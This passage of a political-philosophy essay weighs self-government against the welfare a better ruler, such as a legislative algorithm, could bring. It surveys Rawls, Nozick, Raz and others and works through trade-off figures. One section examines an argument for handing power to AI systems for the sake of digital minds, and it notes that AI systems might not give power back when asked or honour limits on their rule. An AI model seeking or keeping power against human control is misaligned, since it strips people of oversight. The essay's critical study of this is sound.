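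Fitch raises the further difficulty that aggression and collective violence may be natural human capacities too. Nobody thinks a good government would give people the fullest opportunity to use those. Ober replies that his list is minimal, since Aristotle, his critic Hobbes and modern scientists all agree that humans reason, speak and form complex societies. But this shows only that people have these capacities, not that a life goes worse if they never use them in politics. Hobbes, on Ober's reading, accepted the list, and he still recommended giving power to a sovereign.

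### Belonging and alienation

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz begin with nations and similar groups rather than with human nature. They describe groups whose culture affects nearly everything their members do, including the careers open to them, their leisure and how they treat strangers. Tottenham Hotspur supporters and novel readers aren't such groups. Because the group's culture shapes so much of a member's life, she tends to do better when the group prospers, and she may find it harder to respect herself if other people despise it. A group that governs itself can protect its culture and its standing.

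Yet Margalit and Raz say that self-government is "only instrumentally justified". On their account, a good life includes membership of a thriving and respected group, and self-government is a way to protect that membership. Minorities living under hostile majorities can badly need this protection. But the deity's program isn't a hostile majority, and it could write laws that kept every group's language and customs alive. Its subjects wouldn't lose their place in the group either, since Margalit and Raz think that people belong to such groups without having to achieve anything.

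Colonial rule is a real case of one people claiming to govern another better than it could govern itself. Anna Stilz starts from this case in *Decolonization and self-determination* because our moral intuitions about self-determination are strongest there. Many people would think a colony should be free to govern itself even if the colonisers had built good courts and hospitals. Stilz thinks the interest that persistently alienated groups have in redrawing political boundaries justifies such intuitions, and may also support self-determination outside the colonies. Elsewhere, in a passage that Lovett and Zuehl quote, she says that people can experience autonomy under a state if its coercion reflects their own judgments about how they should be governed and by whom.

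Something like this alienation is familiar from private life, where a lodger can obey reasonable house rules and still feel that they are somebody else's. But Stilz's account doesn't explain what would be missing under a ruler the people want. If citizens have thought carefully about the algorithm and believe that it ought to govern them, its laws do reflect their judgment about who should govern. Lovett and Zuehl have a different objection, that Stilz gives self-government a merely protective role. She values it for removing the threat that state coercion poses to freedom, which doesn't arise if a program can't coerce anybody.

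Democracies alienate people too. Estlund calls it a "Holy Grail" of democratic theory to show that democracy can spare people from being ruled against their will, and he doubts that anyone has done so. Someone in a permanent minority, who loses every vote that matters to her, may feel less at home than someone content to be ruled by the algorithm. So Stilz gives a strong reason not to impose a better ruler on people who don't want one, and to let people who accept one get rid of it if they change their minds, but much less reason for willing people to refuse one.

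### Service and moral achievement

Kapelner doubts that having power over other people can be part of anyone's autonomy, so he bases the value of democracy on what citizens do for one another. In a modern society people depend on strangers for nearly everything, and bad rules can leave any of them open to serious wrongs. Citizens can protect one another by making the rules just. Kapelner calls this "active benevolence", Kant's phrase for doing good to people as well as wishing them well. When citizens all do this for one another, they stand in a relation of mutual service, which Kapelner thinks is valuable in itself. With the algorithm, they would live under just laws, but none of them would have done anything to bring justice to the others.

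People sometimes care who does things for them. A man recovering from an operation may be glad that his brother brought him soup, even if the hospital's soup is better, but he wouldn't have wanted his brother to perform the operation. Making laws seems more like performing the operation. A family about to lose its home because of a badly written housing law would presumably prefer a good law written by a program to a bad one written by well-meaning neighbours. So if citizens want to serve one another, perhaps they should let the program write the laws.

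Kapelner could reply that people can do more for each other than arrange good outcomes. A son who pays for excellent nurses but never visits his father hasn't done all he should. That's fair, but it would seem odd for the son to visit *instead of* paying for the nurses. Kapelner doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks that mutual service gives people strong reasons to keep democracy, but that emergencies can outweigh them. Mutual service also exists only to the extent that citizens vote for one another's good, so a majority that votes to make its neighbours' lives worse isn't serving them.

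Sean Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise don't apply when the wise ruler is an AI system. His own objection is that such a system would leave a people without an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a group, whose members could still be brave or generous individually. Better technology wouldn't remove the objection, because it doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes.

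Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is one possible example of such an achievement. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom couldn't vote, had signed petitions against the trade. British people can take some pride in this, along with shame about the trade itself. If the legislative algorithm had been making Britain's laws a century earlier, it would have banned the trade at once. The British would have had nothing to campaign against, and the people whom British traders enslaved would have been far better off. Achievements like abolition require an evil to overcome, and nobody should want an evil to last so that people can take credit for ending it. A defender of Donahue's view would do better to choose an achievement that doesn't require an evil, such as running fair courts for a hundred years.

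Handing over power might also be a moral achievement. If a rich majority gave up its power so that poorer people would have just laws, others might admire this more than anything else the country had done. But the country couldn't do much more of this kind afterwards, so people born later could add very little to its record.

It is also unclear how a people's record benefits any one member. Joint authorship suggests an answer, since someone who signed the petitions for abolition and persuaded her neighbours to sign can think of abolition as partly her own work, while a cousin who took no interest can't, although he belongs to the same people.

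### What Nozick's machine can test

Kapelner and Donahue both think something would be missing under the better ruler even if nobody felt any worse. Robert Nozick proposed a well-known test for claims like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected his readers not to want to spend their lives in the tank. He concluded that people want to do certain things, and don't just want the experience of doing them. The test is to imagine keeping the feelings an activity produces but removing the activity, and to ask whether anything is missing. If something is, the activity was more than a way of getting those feelings.

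We can do the same with self-government. Suppose a country has lively elections and referendums, but the software that counts the votes has a fault that nobody will ever discover. However people vote, the software announces the result that the legislative algorithm would have chosen. The fault has to be an accident, because if a ruler had arranged it, we might object only to the lie. *Self-governing systems* (2025), an article about organisations that combine people with AI, would support that objection, since it counts deceiving people into decisions among the things that undermine their dignity.

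The citizens of this country argue, canvass and learn from their mistakes, so their minds are as active as Mill wanted. They use their reason and their powers of speech, and they feel at home in their institutions. If their political life still lacks something, the reason must be that their efforts decide nothing. They aren't joint authors of their laws, and they are mistaken in thinking that they have given one another justice or achieved something by passing a good law.

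Nozick mentions another machine, which would produce in the real world any result you would have produced. He found this disturbing too, because it would live our lives for us. This machine is closer to the legislative algorithm, which would give citizens real justice rather than an illusion of it, and it is a harder test for defenders of self-government. We are glad to have a machine wash our clothes, but a novelist wouldn't feel the same about a machine that wrote her novels. Defenders have to show that making laws is more like writing a novel than like washing clothes.

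Many people will feel that something is missing in the country with the faulty software, but they may be wrong to trust that feeling. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. In some versions, about half chose to stay. People seem to be partly attached to whatever life they already have, and most readers of democratic theory already live in democracies. If the algorithm had governed a country well for two hundred years, its citizens might not want to accept more illness and worse courts to get a parliament.

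Wanting something also doesn't show that it is good for you. A football supporter may badly want her team to win, but if it loses and she never finds out, her life hasn't obviously gone worse. Similarly, people may want their votes to count without this being part of their well-being. And Nozick's tank would replace a person's whole life, including her marriage and her friends. We can infer little from our horror at losing all of that about how bad it would be to lose self-government, to which many people give a few hours a year.

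### People who live well without politics

Plenty of people seem to live well while taking almost no part in government. Benjamin Constant gave the classic explanation in an 1819 lecture comparing ancient and modern liberty. Citizens of an ancient republic debated war and peace in the public square, voted on laws and judged their officials. In return, they let the community control much of their private lives. They had time for politics because slaves did much of the work, and in a small city each citizen had real influence. In a large commercial country, people have jobs and very little influence, so they mostly want to be left in peace. For them, liberty means being able to choose an occupation, practise a religion and travel without asking permission.

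If taking part in public decisions is necessary for happiness, as Ober says, then a devoted doctor who has a happy family but never votes can't be happy. This is hard to believe. A defender of self-government could make the smaller claim that it is one good among many, and that the doctor has plenty of others. Taking part in politics might still have made her life a little better, as music might have.

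Constant didn't want modern people to give up politics either. He warned that their rulers would gladly spare them the trouble and promise them happiness in return, and he urged his audience to refuse. He also called political liberty the most powerful *means* of self-improvement, which is much closer to Mill's argument than to Ober's.

Another objection is that the ideal is sectarian, because it favours one disputed idea of the good life. A nun or a research chemist may think politics only distracts people from what matters. For this reason, John Rawls thought a liberal state shouldn't be founded on the belief that taking part in politics is the centre of a good life, although he also thought citizens needed to take part to protect their freedoms.

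In *Demopolis*, Ober tries to make self-government attractive to people with very different values. He imagines a state whose residents want to be secure, prosperous and free from tyranny, and who govern themselves to stay that way. As he explains to Fitch, a religious citizen might support political freedom only because it protects her from interference with her worship. Anyone who finds the duties of citizenship too heavy can live there without being a citizen, perhaps paying higher taxes. But this doesn't help in the better-ruler case, because someone who wants self-government only to protect her worship would be just as happy with an algorithm that reliably protected it.

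A better reply is that a disputed idea of the good life may still be true. A woman who thinks governing together is part of living well isn't mistaken just because her neighbours disagree. The objection becomes serious when she wants the whole country to refuse the algorithm, because her neighbours would then have to give up health or income for something they don't value.

Critics can also say that people have enough opportunities for achievement in art, science and local life. People still enjoy playing chess, although computers have been better at it for decades, so it can be worth doing something that a machine does better. Mill thought that taking part in even the smallest public function was useful, and people could run their own schools and parks while the algorithm wrote national laws. But someone who wants to decide with her fellow citizens who may own land or who goes to prison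 can't do that in a choir or a laboratory, though she may find that she can live well without it.

Existing democracies give people little of this good, since some citizens don't vote and others are badly informed, so a country that adopted the algorithm might not lose much. Kapelner answers that we should try to cure democracy's ills by realising rule by the people more fully. That makes sense where improvement is likely. Even a piano that nobody plays has value to a family, because one of the children may learn. But it would be sensible for the family to sell the piano if they needed money for medicine, and a country with urgent needs might likewise be sensible to give up a democracy that offers little self-government.

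### Which accounts answer the charge of fetishism

Mill, Margalit and Raz, and Stilz aren't fetishists, because they can all say what self-government is good for. They appeal to lively minds, self-respect or feeling at home under one's government, and even someone with no attachment to self-government can see that the first two are good. But a ruler might secure both, and people who want a ruler can feel at home under one, so these reasons for keeping self-government could cease to apply.

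Ober's earlier paper has the opposite problem. If people need to use their capacity to join in public decisions, no ruler can use it for them. But a critic who sees no value in making public decisions together won't see why a good life must include using this capacity when it can leave out so many others. Calling it part of human nature restates the attachment to self-government without justifying it. The critic also values the reason, language and sociability that Ober discusses, but people can use those outside politics.

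Kapelner and Donahue have a better argument. People know from private life what it is like to do something for someone else or to correct their own mistake, and a ruler can't do these things for them. Consider a woman who spent ten years campaigning with her neighbours for a law to remove lead from the city's water pipes. She could explain to someone with no interest in politics what she and the others got from doing it together. She would probably add that she wished the pipes had been safe from the start. She can wish that and still value the campaign without being a fetishist. She would be more like the miser if she wanted to keep the lead in the pipes so that the next generation could campaign against it.

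## How much welfare a society may rationally give up

Suppose a better ruler offers to keep every city's water free of lead if the people stop governing themselves. Even if self-government is part of living well, whether they should refuse depends on how much it is worth compared with clean water, longer lives and everything else the ruler could bring.

People can value self-government for its own sake and still give it up for a large enough gain in welfare, because other things can outweigh even what people value for its own sake. A man who loves his garden, for example, may sell the house to pay for his daughter's operation. Refusing every offer also doesn't show that someone values a thing for its own sake. A diabetic with one supply of insulin won't sell it for any sum, though he values it only for what it does.

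A defender of self-government can, without contradicting herself, say how much welfare she would give up for it. It is harder to say how she should decide the amount. She could hold that self-government always comes before welfare, or that it comes first unless enough welfare is at stake. She could also trade one for the other at some rate, or deny that anyone can measure them against each other.

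### Absolute priority

John Rawls is the best-known defender of absolute priority, though he gives it to a family of liberties. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he lists freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the rights that go with the rule of law, and he gives them "absolute weight" against the public good. For Rawls, a government may not take the vote from a group to stop it from blocking policies that would make the economy grow. It may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. This holds even if the people who lose the liberty are the ones who gain from the growth, so a whole nation would be wrong to give up its vote for higher incomes.

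One good has lexical priority over another when no gain in the second can justify any loss of the first. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, points out that a good's importance isn't enough to justify giving it this priority. Self-respect is very important, for example, but people sensibly risk a little of it for other things. He thinks one of Rawls's arguments does justify the priority of liberty. In this argument, people have an interest in achieving their aims, but a higher interest in being free to choose and change them. Money can't make up for losing that freedom, because it only helps people pursue whatever aims they have. Freedom of speech and conscience are conditions of choosing freely, so they come before money too.

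This argument works much better for freedom of speech than for the vote. Someone can become a Buddhist, or give up law for carpentry, without voting. Taylor sees the difficulty and imagines elections in which a random 10 per cent of people may vote. The voters would represent the same interests as before, everyone else would save time, and nobody's freedom of speech would be in more danger. If the vote matters only because it protects other liberties, it is hard to object to this arrangement, or to a perfectly just algorithm that protected them even better. Taylor suggests that political liberties might instead get their priority from people's interest in developing and using a sense of justice, which they do by making laws. But people also use a sense of justice as parents, neighbours and employers.

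Rawls says that he counts self-government as one important value among others, and he contrasts his view with that of Alexander Meiklejohn, an American writer on free speech who often seems to treat it as overriding. Rawls also gives the basic liberties absolute weight against perfectionist values, meaning ideals of human excellence. Someone who defends self-government as part of living well appeals to something like such an ideal, so she would need her own argument for giving it absolute priority.

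The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked an earlier version of Rawls's argument. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who in it they would be, and assumes they would guard against the worst outcome. According to the university course notes *Hart on Rawls on liberty*, Hart replied that such people couldn't tell which outcome was worst. They might end up poor in a society that never trades liberty for wealth, or short of liberty in one that does. In his 1981 lecture, Rawls answered Hart by basing the priority of liberty on an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons, rather than on rational self-interest alone, but this answer works only for readers who share that ideal.

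Risk creates a more general problem. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what someone who gives one value absolute priority should do when an action might damage that value. Almost everything a government does slightly changes the chance of a coup or a rigged election. If every such change counts, a country must close its hospitals to pay for slightly safer ballot boxes. If only certain damage counts, the priority never applies, because nothing in politics is certain.

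The country could instead set a limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of losing self-government for good. Suppose letting a computer system run the courts carries a 0.8 per cent chance of this, and letting one run the central bank carries another 0.8 per cent. Each plan is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of nearly 1.6 per cent, which exceeds the limit. Huemer thinks two acceptable acts shouldn't add up to an unacceptable one. One could reply that the country should apply its limit to the total, since two medicines can each be safe but dangerous together. But then it could accept whichever plan came up first and would have to reject the other, even if the other would save far more lives.

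*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) shows how decision theory could make room for absolute priority. If a death is infinitely bad, then every action with any chance of causing one is equally bad, and a doctor has no reason to prefer the safest drug. Smith instead measures value on several separate scales and lets people ignore small enough risks. Most of us would drive to a chemist to buy a friend headache tablets, even though the drive could kill someone. Smith proposes that whether a risk is small enough to ignore should depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, not on its probability. This might let a country give self-government absolute priority without spending everything on elections. It doesn't show that self-government deserves such priority, and Smith doesn't argue that anything does.

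### Priority up to a threshold

Rawls gives liberty priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", when a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth would let it establish the basic liberties and let people use them fully if it had the political will. He says the society needn't be especially wealthy, and he thought the United States clearly met the conditions.

Taylor, who defends the absolute priority of liberty, asks how wealthy a country must be before that priority applies. It might need only enough to pay for courts and police. It might also need schools, newspapers and enough leisure for people to think about how they want to live. Or it might need to give people the means to carry out their plans, such as business loans and grants for artists. Taylor thinks that schools and leisure are enough. If a country waited to prioritize liberty until everyone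 had loans and grants, it would sacrifice people's freedom to choose their aims in order to help them achieve those aims. But if people have no schools or leisure, and limiting liberty for a time is the best way to provide them, he thinks that insisting on its priority would "fetishize" liberty, because doing so would defeat liberty's purpose.

A threshold can also depend on what is at stake. On this view, a people should keep governing itself when a ruler offers small or moderate improvements, such as a bit more convenience, but should accept the ruler when the alternative is a catastrophe, such as half the population starving. Most of us treat promises this way. You shouldn't break a promise to meet a friend just because you'd have slightly more fun elsewhere, but you should break it to take an injured stranger to hospital.

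The threshold is hard to place. Suppose a people would refuse a ruler who prevented 9,999 deaths a year but accept one who prevented 10,000. One more life would then decide whether they gave up self-government, though nobody thinks a single life is worth more than a country's self-government. Laws often contain arbitrary limits, such as a minimum driving age, because a simple limit is easier to apply than a judgment about each driver's maturity. But a people deciding whether to accept a ruler have only one case to judge. If each additional life saved makes the ruler's offer slightly better, they might as well compare the deaths prevented with the loss of self-government directly.

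### A rate of exchange

A society that compares welfare and self-government directly needs some idea of how much welfare would make up for a given loss of self-government. The rate can vary. Citizens might need far more welfare to make up for losing their last elected body than for losing control of the parking rules.

The best argument for having a rate of exchange between welfare and self-government is that people who don't have one waste things they value. Countries already spend money on self-government that could go to hospitals, but they limit how much. Suppose a country spends $100 million on polling stations in remote villages but refuses to spend $10 million on a reform that would give citizens just as much influence. If it had funded the reform instead of the stations, it would have the same amount of self-government and $90 million more for hospitals. To avoid such mistakes, it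 has to use roughly the same rate in all its decisions.

In a passage that Taylor quotes, Rawls denied that there is always a rate at which it is rational to trade any human interest for any other. One reason to agree is that such a rate seems to put self-government up for sale. If citizens value it at 10 per cent of their income, a mining company that offered them 11 per cent could take over the country, and the poorest countries would be the cheapest to buy. This is a good reason to outlaw the sale of governments, since buyers generally want power for their own purposes, but a weaker reason to refuse a ruler who is stipulated to govern well.

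It also matters who sets the rate. If experts work out how much welfare self-government is worth to a people, and the people must act on the result, the experts have made one of that people's most important decisions for them. The rate therefore has to come from the citizens' own judgment, though many of them will never have thought about it.

### Values without a common measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some philosophers use "incommensurable" to mean that two things have no common unit, though one can still say which is better. Others, including Joseph Raz, use it to mean that one can't say which is better.

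Suppose a student could become a solicitor or a clarinettist, and after long thought she can't say that either career would be better. An extra $500 a year for the solicitor probably wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two careers were exactly equally good. Raz takes cases like this as a sign that the options are incomparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two things can instead be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

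A people might be in the student's position, unable to say whether governing itself is better or worse than having 2,000 fewer deaths a year, and no more certain if the ruler offered 2,010. If the options are on a par, it may reasonably choose either. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a range of values can't represent parity. An estimate that self-government is worth between 3 and 10 per cent of income, for example, may describe only how unsure people are about the right figure.

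This view explains why two similar countries could answer the ruler differently without either being foolish. But it also seems to allow a series of reasonable choices that makes a country worse off. Suppose that having the ruler and 8,000 avoidable deaths a year is on a par with self-government and 10,000 deaths, and also with self-government and 10,500. A country that starts with 10,000 deaths could accept the ruler, change its mind, and end up governing itself with 500 more deaths a year than before. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up earlier. Parity also can't cover every case, since nobody thinks that self-government is on a par with the survival of half the population. At some point the ruler's offer is better, and the people still have to decide roughly where that point is.

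Raz has another reason to doubt that people can compare such things. Most of us would refuse to give up a friend for money and would resent the suggestion that we might. Raz thinks this refusal is part of being a friend, so a person who would consider the offer isn't capable of friendship. A citizen might feel the same about an offer to buy her country's parliament. Chang disputes Raz's account in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. One can refuse the money because a friend is worth far more, which is itself a comparison. A woman who would never sell a friendship might also move abroad to look after her mother, knowing that the friendship won't survive. Refusing money for a thing doesn't commit us to keeping it whatever else is at stake, so citizens who wouldn't sell their parliament might still give it up for a ruler who prevents deaths.

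### A worked example

A worked example can help even someone who doubts that self-government has a monetary value, because it shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a country has 10 million people with an average income of $40,000, and a ruler would prevent 2,000 deaths a year that happen under self-government. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the benefit of having the ruler is $20 billion a year, or $2,000 a person, which is 5 per cent of average income.

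The $10 million figure means that people would each pay about $2,000 to avoid a 1-in-5,000 chance of dying in the next year, which is the average chance when 2,000 out of 10 million people die. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

If citizens value self-government at 3 per cent of their income, or $1,200 a year, they should accept the ruler, because each gains $800 more than she loses. If they value it at 10 per cent, or $4,000, they should refuse, because accepting would leave each $2,000 worse off. Neither group is making a fetish of self-government, since they agree about what the ruler would do and about the value of preventing deaths, and both would accept a ruler who offered enough.

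Now suppose that each year there is a 1-in-200 chance that the ruler will fail in a way nobody can reverse, costing each person ten years' income. The sum becomes:

net gain from the ruler = *B* − *S* − *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the benefit of the ruler, *S* is the value of self-government, *p* is the yearly chance of failure and *L* is the loss if it happens. Ten years' income is $400,000, and a 1-in-200 chance of losing it costs $2,000 a year on average, which cancels the whole gain. Even people who don't value self-government would have no reason to prefer the ruler, and those who value it at 3 per cent should now refuse.

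If the people could remove a failed ruler and recover within a year, the failure might cost them only one year's income. The same 1-in-200 chance would then cost $200 a year. The table gives the net gain from accepting the ruler, as a percentage of income:

| Value of self-government | No risk of failure | Failure costs one year's income | Failure costs ten years' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | +5 | +4.5 | 0 |
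| 3 per cent | +2 | +1.5 | −3 |
| 10 per cent | −5 | −5.5 | −10 |

On these figures, being able to take power back is worth $1,800 a year to each citizen, more than self-government is worth to the people who value it at 3 per cent. These people also keep some self-government if they can remove the ruler, so the table probably overstates their loss from a revocable handover.

A yearly risk of failure of 1 in 200 adds up to about 22 per cent over fifty years and 39 per cent over a century. People who value self-government at 3 per cent should accept an irreversible handover only if the yearly risk is below 1 in 500. It would be very hard to know this from experience, since as a rule of thumb it takes about 1,500 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is that low. A hundred countries could collect that much experience in fifteen years, but not if they all used the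 same system, because one hidden fault could then affect them all.

Democracies can fail disastrously too, so the sum should include only the extra risk the ruler adds. If a democracy has a 1-in-300 chance each year of an equally bad collapse, and the ruler would remove that danger, then a ruler with a 1-in-200 chance of failure adds only 1 in 600 to the yearly risk. The average cost of failure would fall from $2,000 a year to about $667, and people who value self-government at 3 per cent should, by a narrow margin, accept the ruler after all.

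### What the average hides

The $2,000 is an average, and no one's life would improve by that amount. If the people refuse the ruler, 2,000 of them die in the first year. The other 9,998,000 keep their self-government and lose nothing else, unless a relative or friend is among the dead. The average fairly describes the choice only if everyone faces about the same risk and nobody knows who will die.

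Suppose instead that all the deaths happen among 100,000 people who live near old chemical works. Their chance of dying is 1 in 50 each year, and everyone else's is zero. If citizens value self-government at 10 per cent of income, it is still worth $40 billion in total, more than the $20 billion that the lives are worth. But now the other 9.9 million people keep something they enjoy while all the deaths fall on a small group they can easily outvote.

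The average value of self-government also doesn't show how much people differ in valuing it. A figure of 10 per cent could mean that everyone would give up a tenth of their income, or that a tenth of the people would give up all of theirs and the rest nothing. In the second case, most citizens would be risking their lives for a good that only a few of them want.

Using money also distorts the comparison. Poorer people can't pay as much to avoid the same risk, so a calculation based on what people would pay gives their lives less weight. Using the same figure for every life avoids this. But if the value of self-government still depends on what people would pay for it, rich citizens will count for more than poor citizens who value it just as much.

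Finally, the sum treats self-government as if each person consumed her own share of it, like electricity. A citizen who would give up 10 per cent of her income for self-government may want it only if her neighbours do too. If most of them would rather have the ruler, it may be worth much less to her. How much people are actually willing to give up is a separate empirical question.

### Whose welfare voters spend

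A woman may run her own shop when she could earn more working for someone else, or refuse an operation that would give her another five years. She is giving up her own money and years of her own life. If every citizen accepted a 1-in-5,000 risk of death each year to govern herself, it would be hard to fault the choice. But people who vote to keep self-government also accept the risk on behalf of others.

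If a fifth of the population are children and the deaths are spread evenly across ages, 400 of the 2,000 people who die each year are children. They die before they are old enough to vote. Children who survive will at least share in self-government later. Members of a minority that is always outvoted may get little from self-government at any age, and they may also face more of the risk, as poor people living near chemical works usually do.

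Foreigners get nothing from another country's self-government, yet that country's decisions about emissions, vaccines and arms sales can cause or prevent deaths abroad. Suppose replacing self-government with a ruler would prevent 2,000 deaths in other countries. Citizens who refused would be asking foreigners to die for a good that foreigners don't share. However highly the citizens valued self-government, that wouldn't answer the foreigners' complaint. It doesn't follow that foreigners may impose the ruler by force, since empires have often claimed to be saving lives. The citizens could also prevent most of the harm themselves by selling fewer weapons or cutting emissions faster.

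The same is true at home, and it suggests a test of how much the majority really values self-government. If each citizen values it at $4,000 a year and the ruler is worth only $2,000, they could tax themselves $2,000 each, spend the $20 billion on preventing deaths by other means, and still be better off than under the ruler. They might not save all 2,000 people, because the ruler is better at preventing deaths. But a majority that refuses both the ruler and the tax is willing to give up other people's lives for self-government, but not its own money.

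Later generations can lose from either decision. If today's voters refuse the ruler, some people who might have had children and grandchildren will die. If they accept and can't reverse the decision, their descendants will have no say in it. These losses seem unequal, because a people that refuses the ruler can still accept later. But this is a reason to wait only if waiting does fairly little harm. At 2,000 deaths a year, a country that spent thirty years making sure the ruler was safe would have let 60,000 people die.

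### When the stakes are very large

The largest group that human self-government might harm doesn't exist yet. Bentham's Bulldog's case for a handover, a guest essay that the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026, rests partly on the claim that nearly all future beings with feelings will probably be digital minds (conscious computer programs), because people could make them in enormous numbers. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times more of them than humans, but warns against taking the number too literally. Humans might ignore these minds' interests or let them suffer on a vast scale, as people have often done to those unlike themselves. If AI systems were more likely to consider those interests, a handover would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

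Bentham's Bulldog compares this to taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent. Almost everyone would agree to that, and someone who didn't would be making a fetish of the vote. But in this comparison we know the war will happen if she keeps her vote and won't if she loses it. We don't know anything like that about the distant future.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how reliable the AI systems are. A large number of digital minds makes the loss of human votes look small, but it also multiplies the harm from the systems' mistakes. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI rule would make each digital mind's life better by one unit, and a 40 per cent chance that it would make it worse by two. The expected result is a loss of 0.2 units per mind, or 200 trillion units for a quadrillion minds. The number of future minds is thus a strong reason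 to find out whether AI systems would govern better than humans, and a reason to hand over power only if they would.

Bentham's Bulldog expects that people will be able to check whether advanced AI systems are trustworthy fairly soon after they arrive. If so, society might lose little by waiting, since most of the universe's resources are so far away that reaching them would take a very long time. Bentham's Bulldog replies that rapid technological change may require decisions faster than humans can make them well, and that humans who keep power might also do permanent damage. The essay denies that leaving power with humans who might pass it to AI is obviously safer than giving it to AI that might pass it back, because the answer depends on which of them would give it up. People have voted to give away power many times, and it is hard to know what a far more intelligent ruler would do if asked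 to resign. The essay recommends that an early handover include a legal process for taking power back, comparable to a constitutional convention.

The assumption about scale also combines two groups of digital minds. Some may exist whoever is in charge, and humans might mistreat them. Others would exist only if AI systems filled distant galaxies with happy minds. It is much easier to believe that we should protect the first group than that we owe anything to the second. Many people think there is nothing wrong with leaving a planet empty, because doing so deprives nobody. Bentham's Bulldog answers that many versions of this view still support creating happy minds that are continuous with existing people, but this argument wouldn't necessarily justify creating a quadrillion strangers.

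Nobody knows whether a computer program can have feelings. Bentham's Bulldog says that even a low probability is enough, because the numbers are so large. If the chance were 1 per cent, a quadrillion possible minds for each human would still count as ten trillion. But if we multiply like this without limit, anyone can outweigh any objection by describing a big enough benefit, however unlikely it is. A 1 per cent chance of causing enormous suffering is still too large to ignore, and it gives people a good reason to study digital minds carefully and to avoid making huge numbers of them before they know more. It is less obviously a reason to give up self-government, because a self-governing people could do both.

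The essay also argues that keeping humans in charge would itself disenfranchise people if digital minds count as people, because in a world with vast numbers of them, the only way to prevent a handover would be to deny them the vote. This is a serious point about minds that already exist. But someone has to decide how many to create, and each one would be a new voter. A company that could copy a program a billion times in an afternoon could choose the next government. Until a society can control this, it can reasonably refuse to let anyone create that many voters. It would still owe decent treatment to any minds that existed.

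Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise in which humans would give up much less. They would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Hardly anyone's ordinary hopes involve distant galaxies, so most people would keep nearly everything they wanted, and they could still write their own pension laws and argue about their schools. This is a much better proposal than a complete handover, and it also weakens the argument for one. If nearly all the value is in distant space, the huge amount of welfare at stake is no reason to let AI systems govern Earth. The main difficulty is enforcement. The systems would control far more resources than humans did, so human control of the solar system would last only as long as the systems chose to respect the agreement. Republicans such as Philip Pettit would say that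 humans still had a master.

### Injustice to people alive now

Lovett and Zuehl accept losses for the sake of self-government, since they grant that grave injustice gives their own society weighty reasons to adopt the legislative algorithm. The people who would gain from it already exist and have plainly been wronged, so these reasons don't depend on how many people might live in distant galaxies in a million years, or on whether digital minds can feel pain.

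Their theory of what makes self-government valuable may even strengthen these reasons. They value it mainly as a positive good, like a career a person has chosen, rather than as protection against a wrong. We usually think people should give up some of the good in their own lives if that is the only way to stop treating others unjustly. A slave owner, for example, couldn't justify keeping his slaves by pointing out that his plantation was his life's work.

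These reasons for a handover don't establish how much injustice would be enough. Lechterman says it is unclear how much weight to give to people's interest in seeing their social world as their own making, and that many might trade it for dramatic reductions in injustice. Each reason is also weaker if a country can correct the injustice itself. A country that is about to release people it has wrongly imprisoned has less reason to adopt the algorithm than one that has ignored them for thirty years. Because the voters who would keep power aren't the ones in prison, they are badly placed to judge which kind of country they live in.

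## What people have been willing to give up

The figures of 3 and 10 per cent of income in the worked example were invented. Researchers have looked for real figures in surveys, laboratory games and studies of happiness, and voters have occasionally had to weigh self-government against money when voting. The amounts range from a few pounds a week to several times a person's income.

What people will give up for self-government varies so much partly because they can refuse a ruler for very different reasons. One person wants a share in making the laws. Another expects any unelected ruler to be brutal, and a third would accept a brutal ruler as long as he wasn't foreign. Only the first cares about helping to write the laws. The second distrusts rulers and the third cares about his nation, so neither has much reason to refuse the legislative algorithm.

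### The price of free elections

In most countries, over 90 per cent of people tell pollsters that they prefer democracy to the alternatives, but saying so costs them nothing. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, tried to find out what they would give up for it. In late 2021 and early 2022 they surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways:

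- whether people chose the national government in free elections
- whether there was a public health system
- whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead
- how unequal incomes were
- the average income
- what the respondent herself would earn

Nobody had to name a price for democracy, which few people could do sensibly. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one raised a society's rating on average, and then get the price by division:

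price of free elections = (rise in rating from free elections) ÷ (rise in rating from an extra 100 per cent of average income)

For example, if free elections added two points to a society's rating and raising a person's income by the country's average added one, elections would be worth two average incomes. The table gives estimates of how much a person's own income would have to rise to make up for losing each feature, as a percentage of the country's average income.

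| Feature lost | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168 | 236 | 219 |
| Public health system | 65 | 200 | 54 |
| Effort matters more than connections | 15 | 55 | 40 |

The survey put average income in the United States at $6,000 a month, so an American earning that much would want about $13,000 a month more before giving up free elections. These estimates are imprecise, and the French figure, for example, could plausibly be anything from about 125 to 350 per cent.

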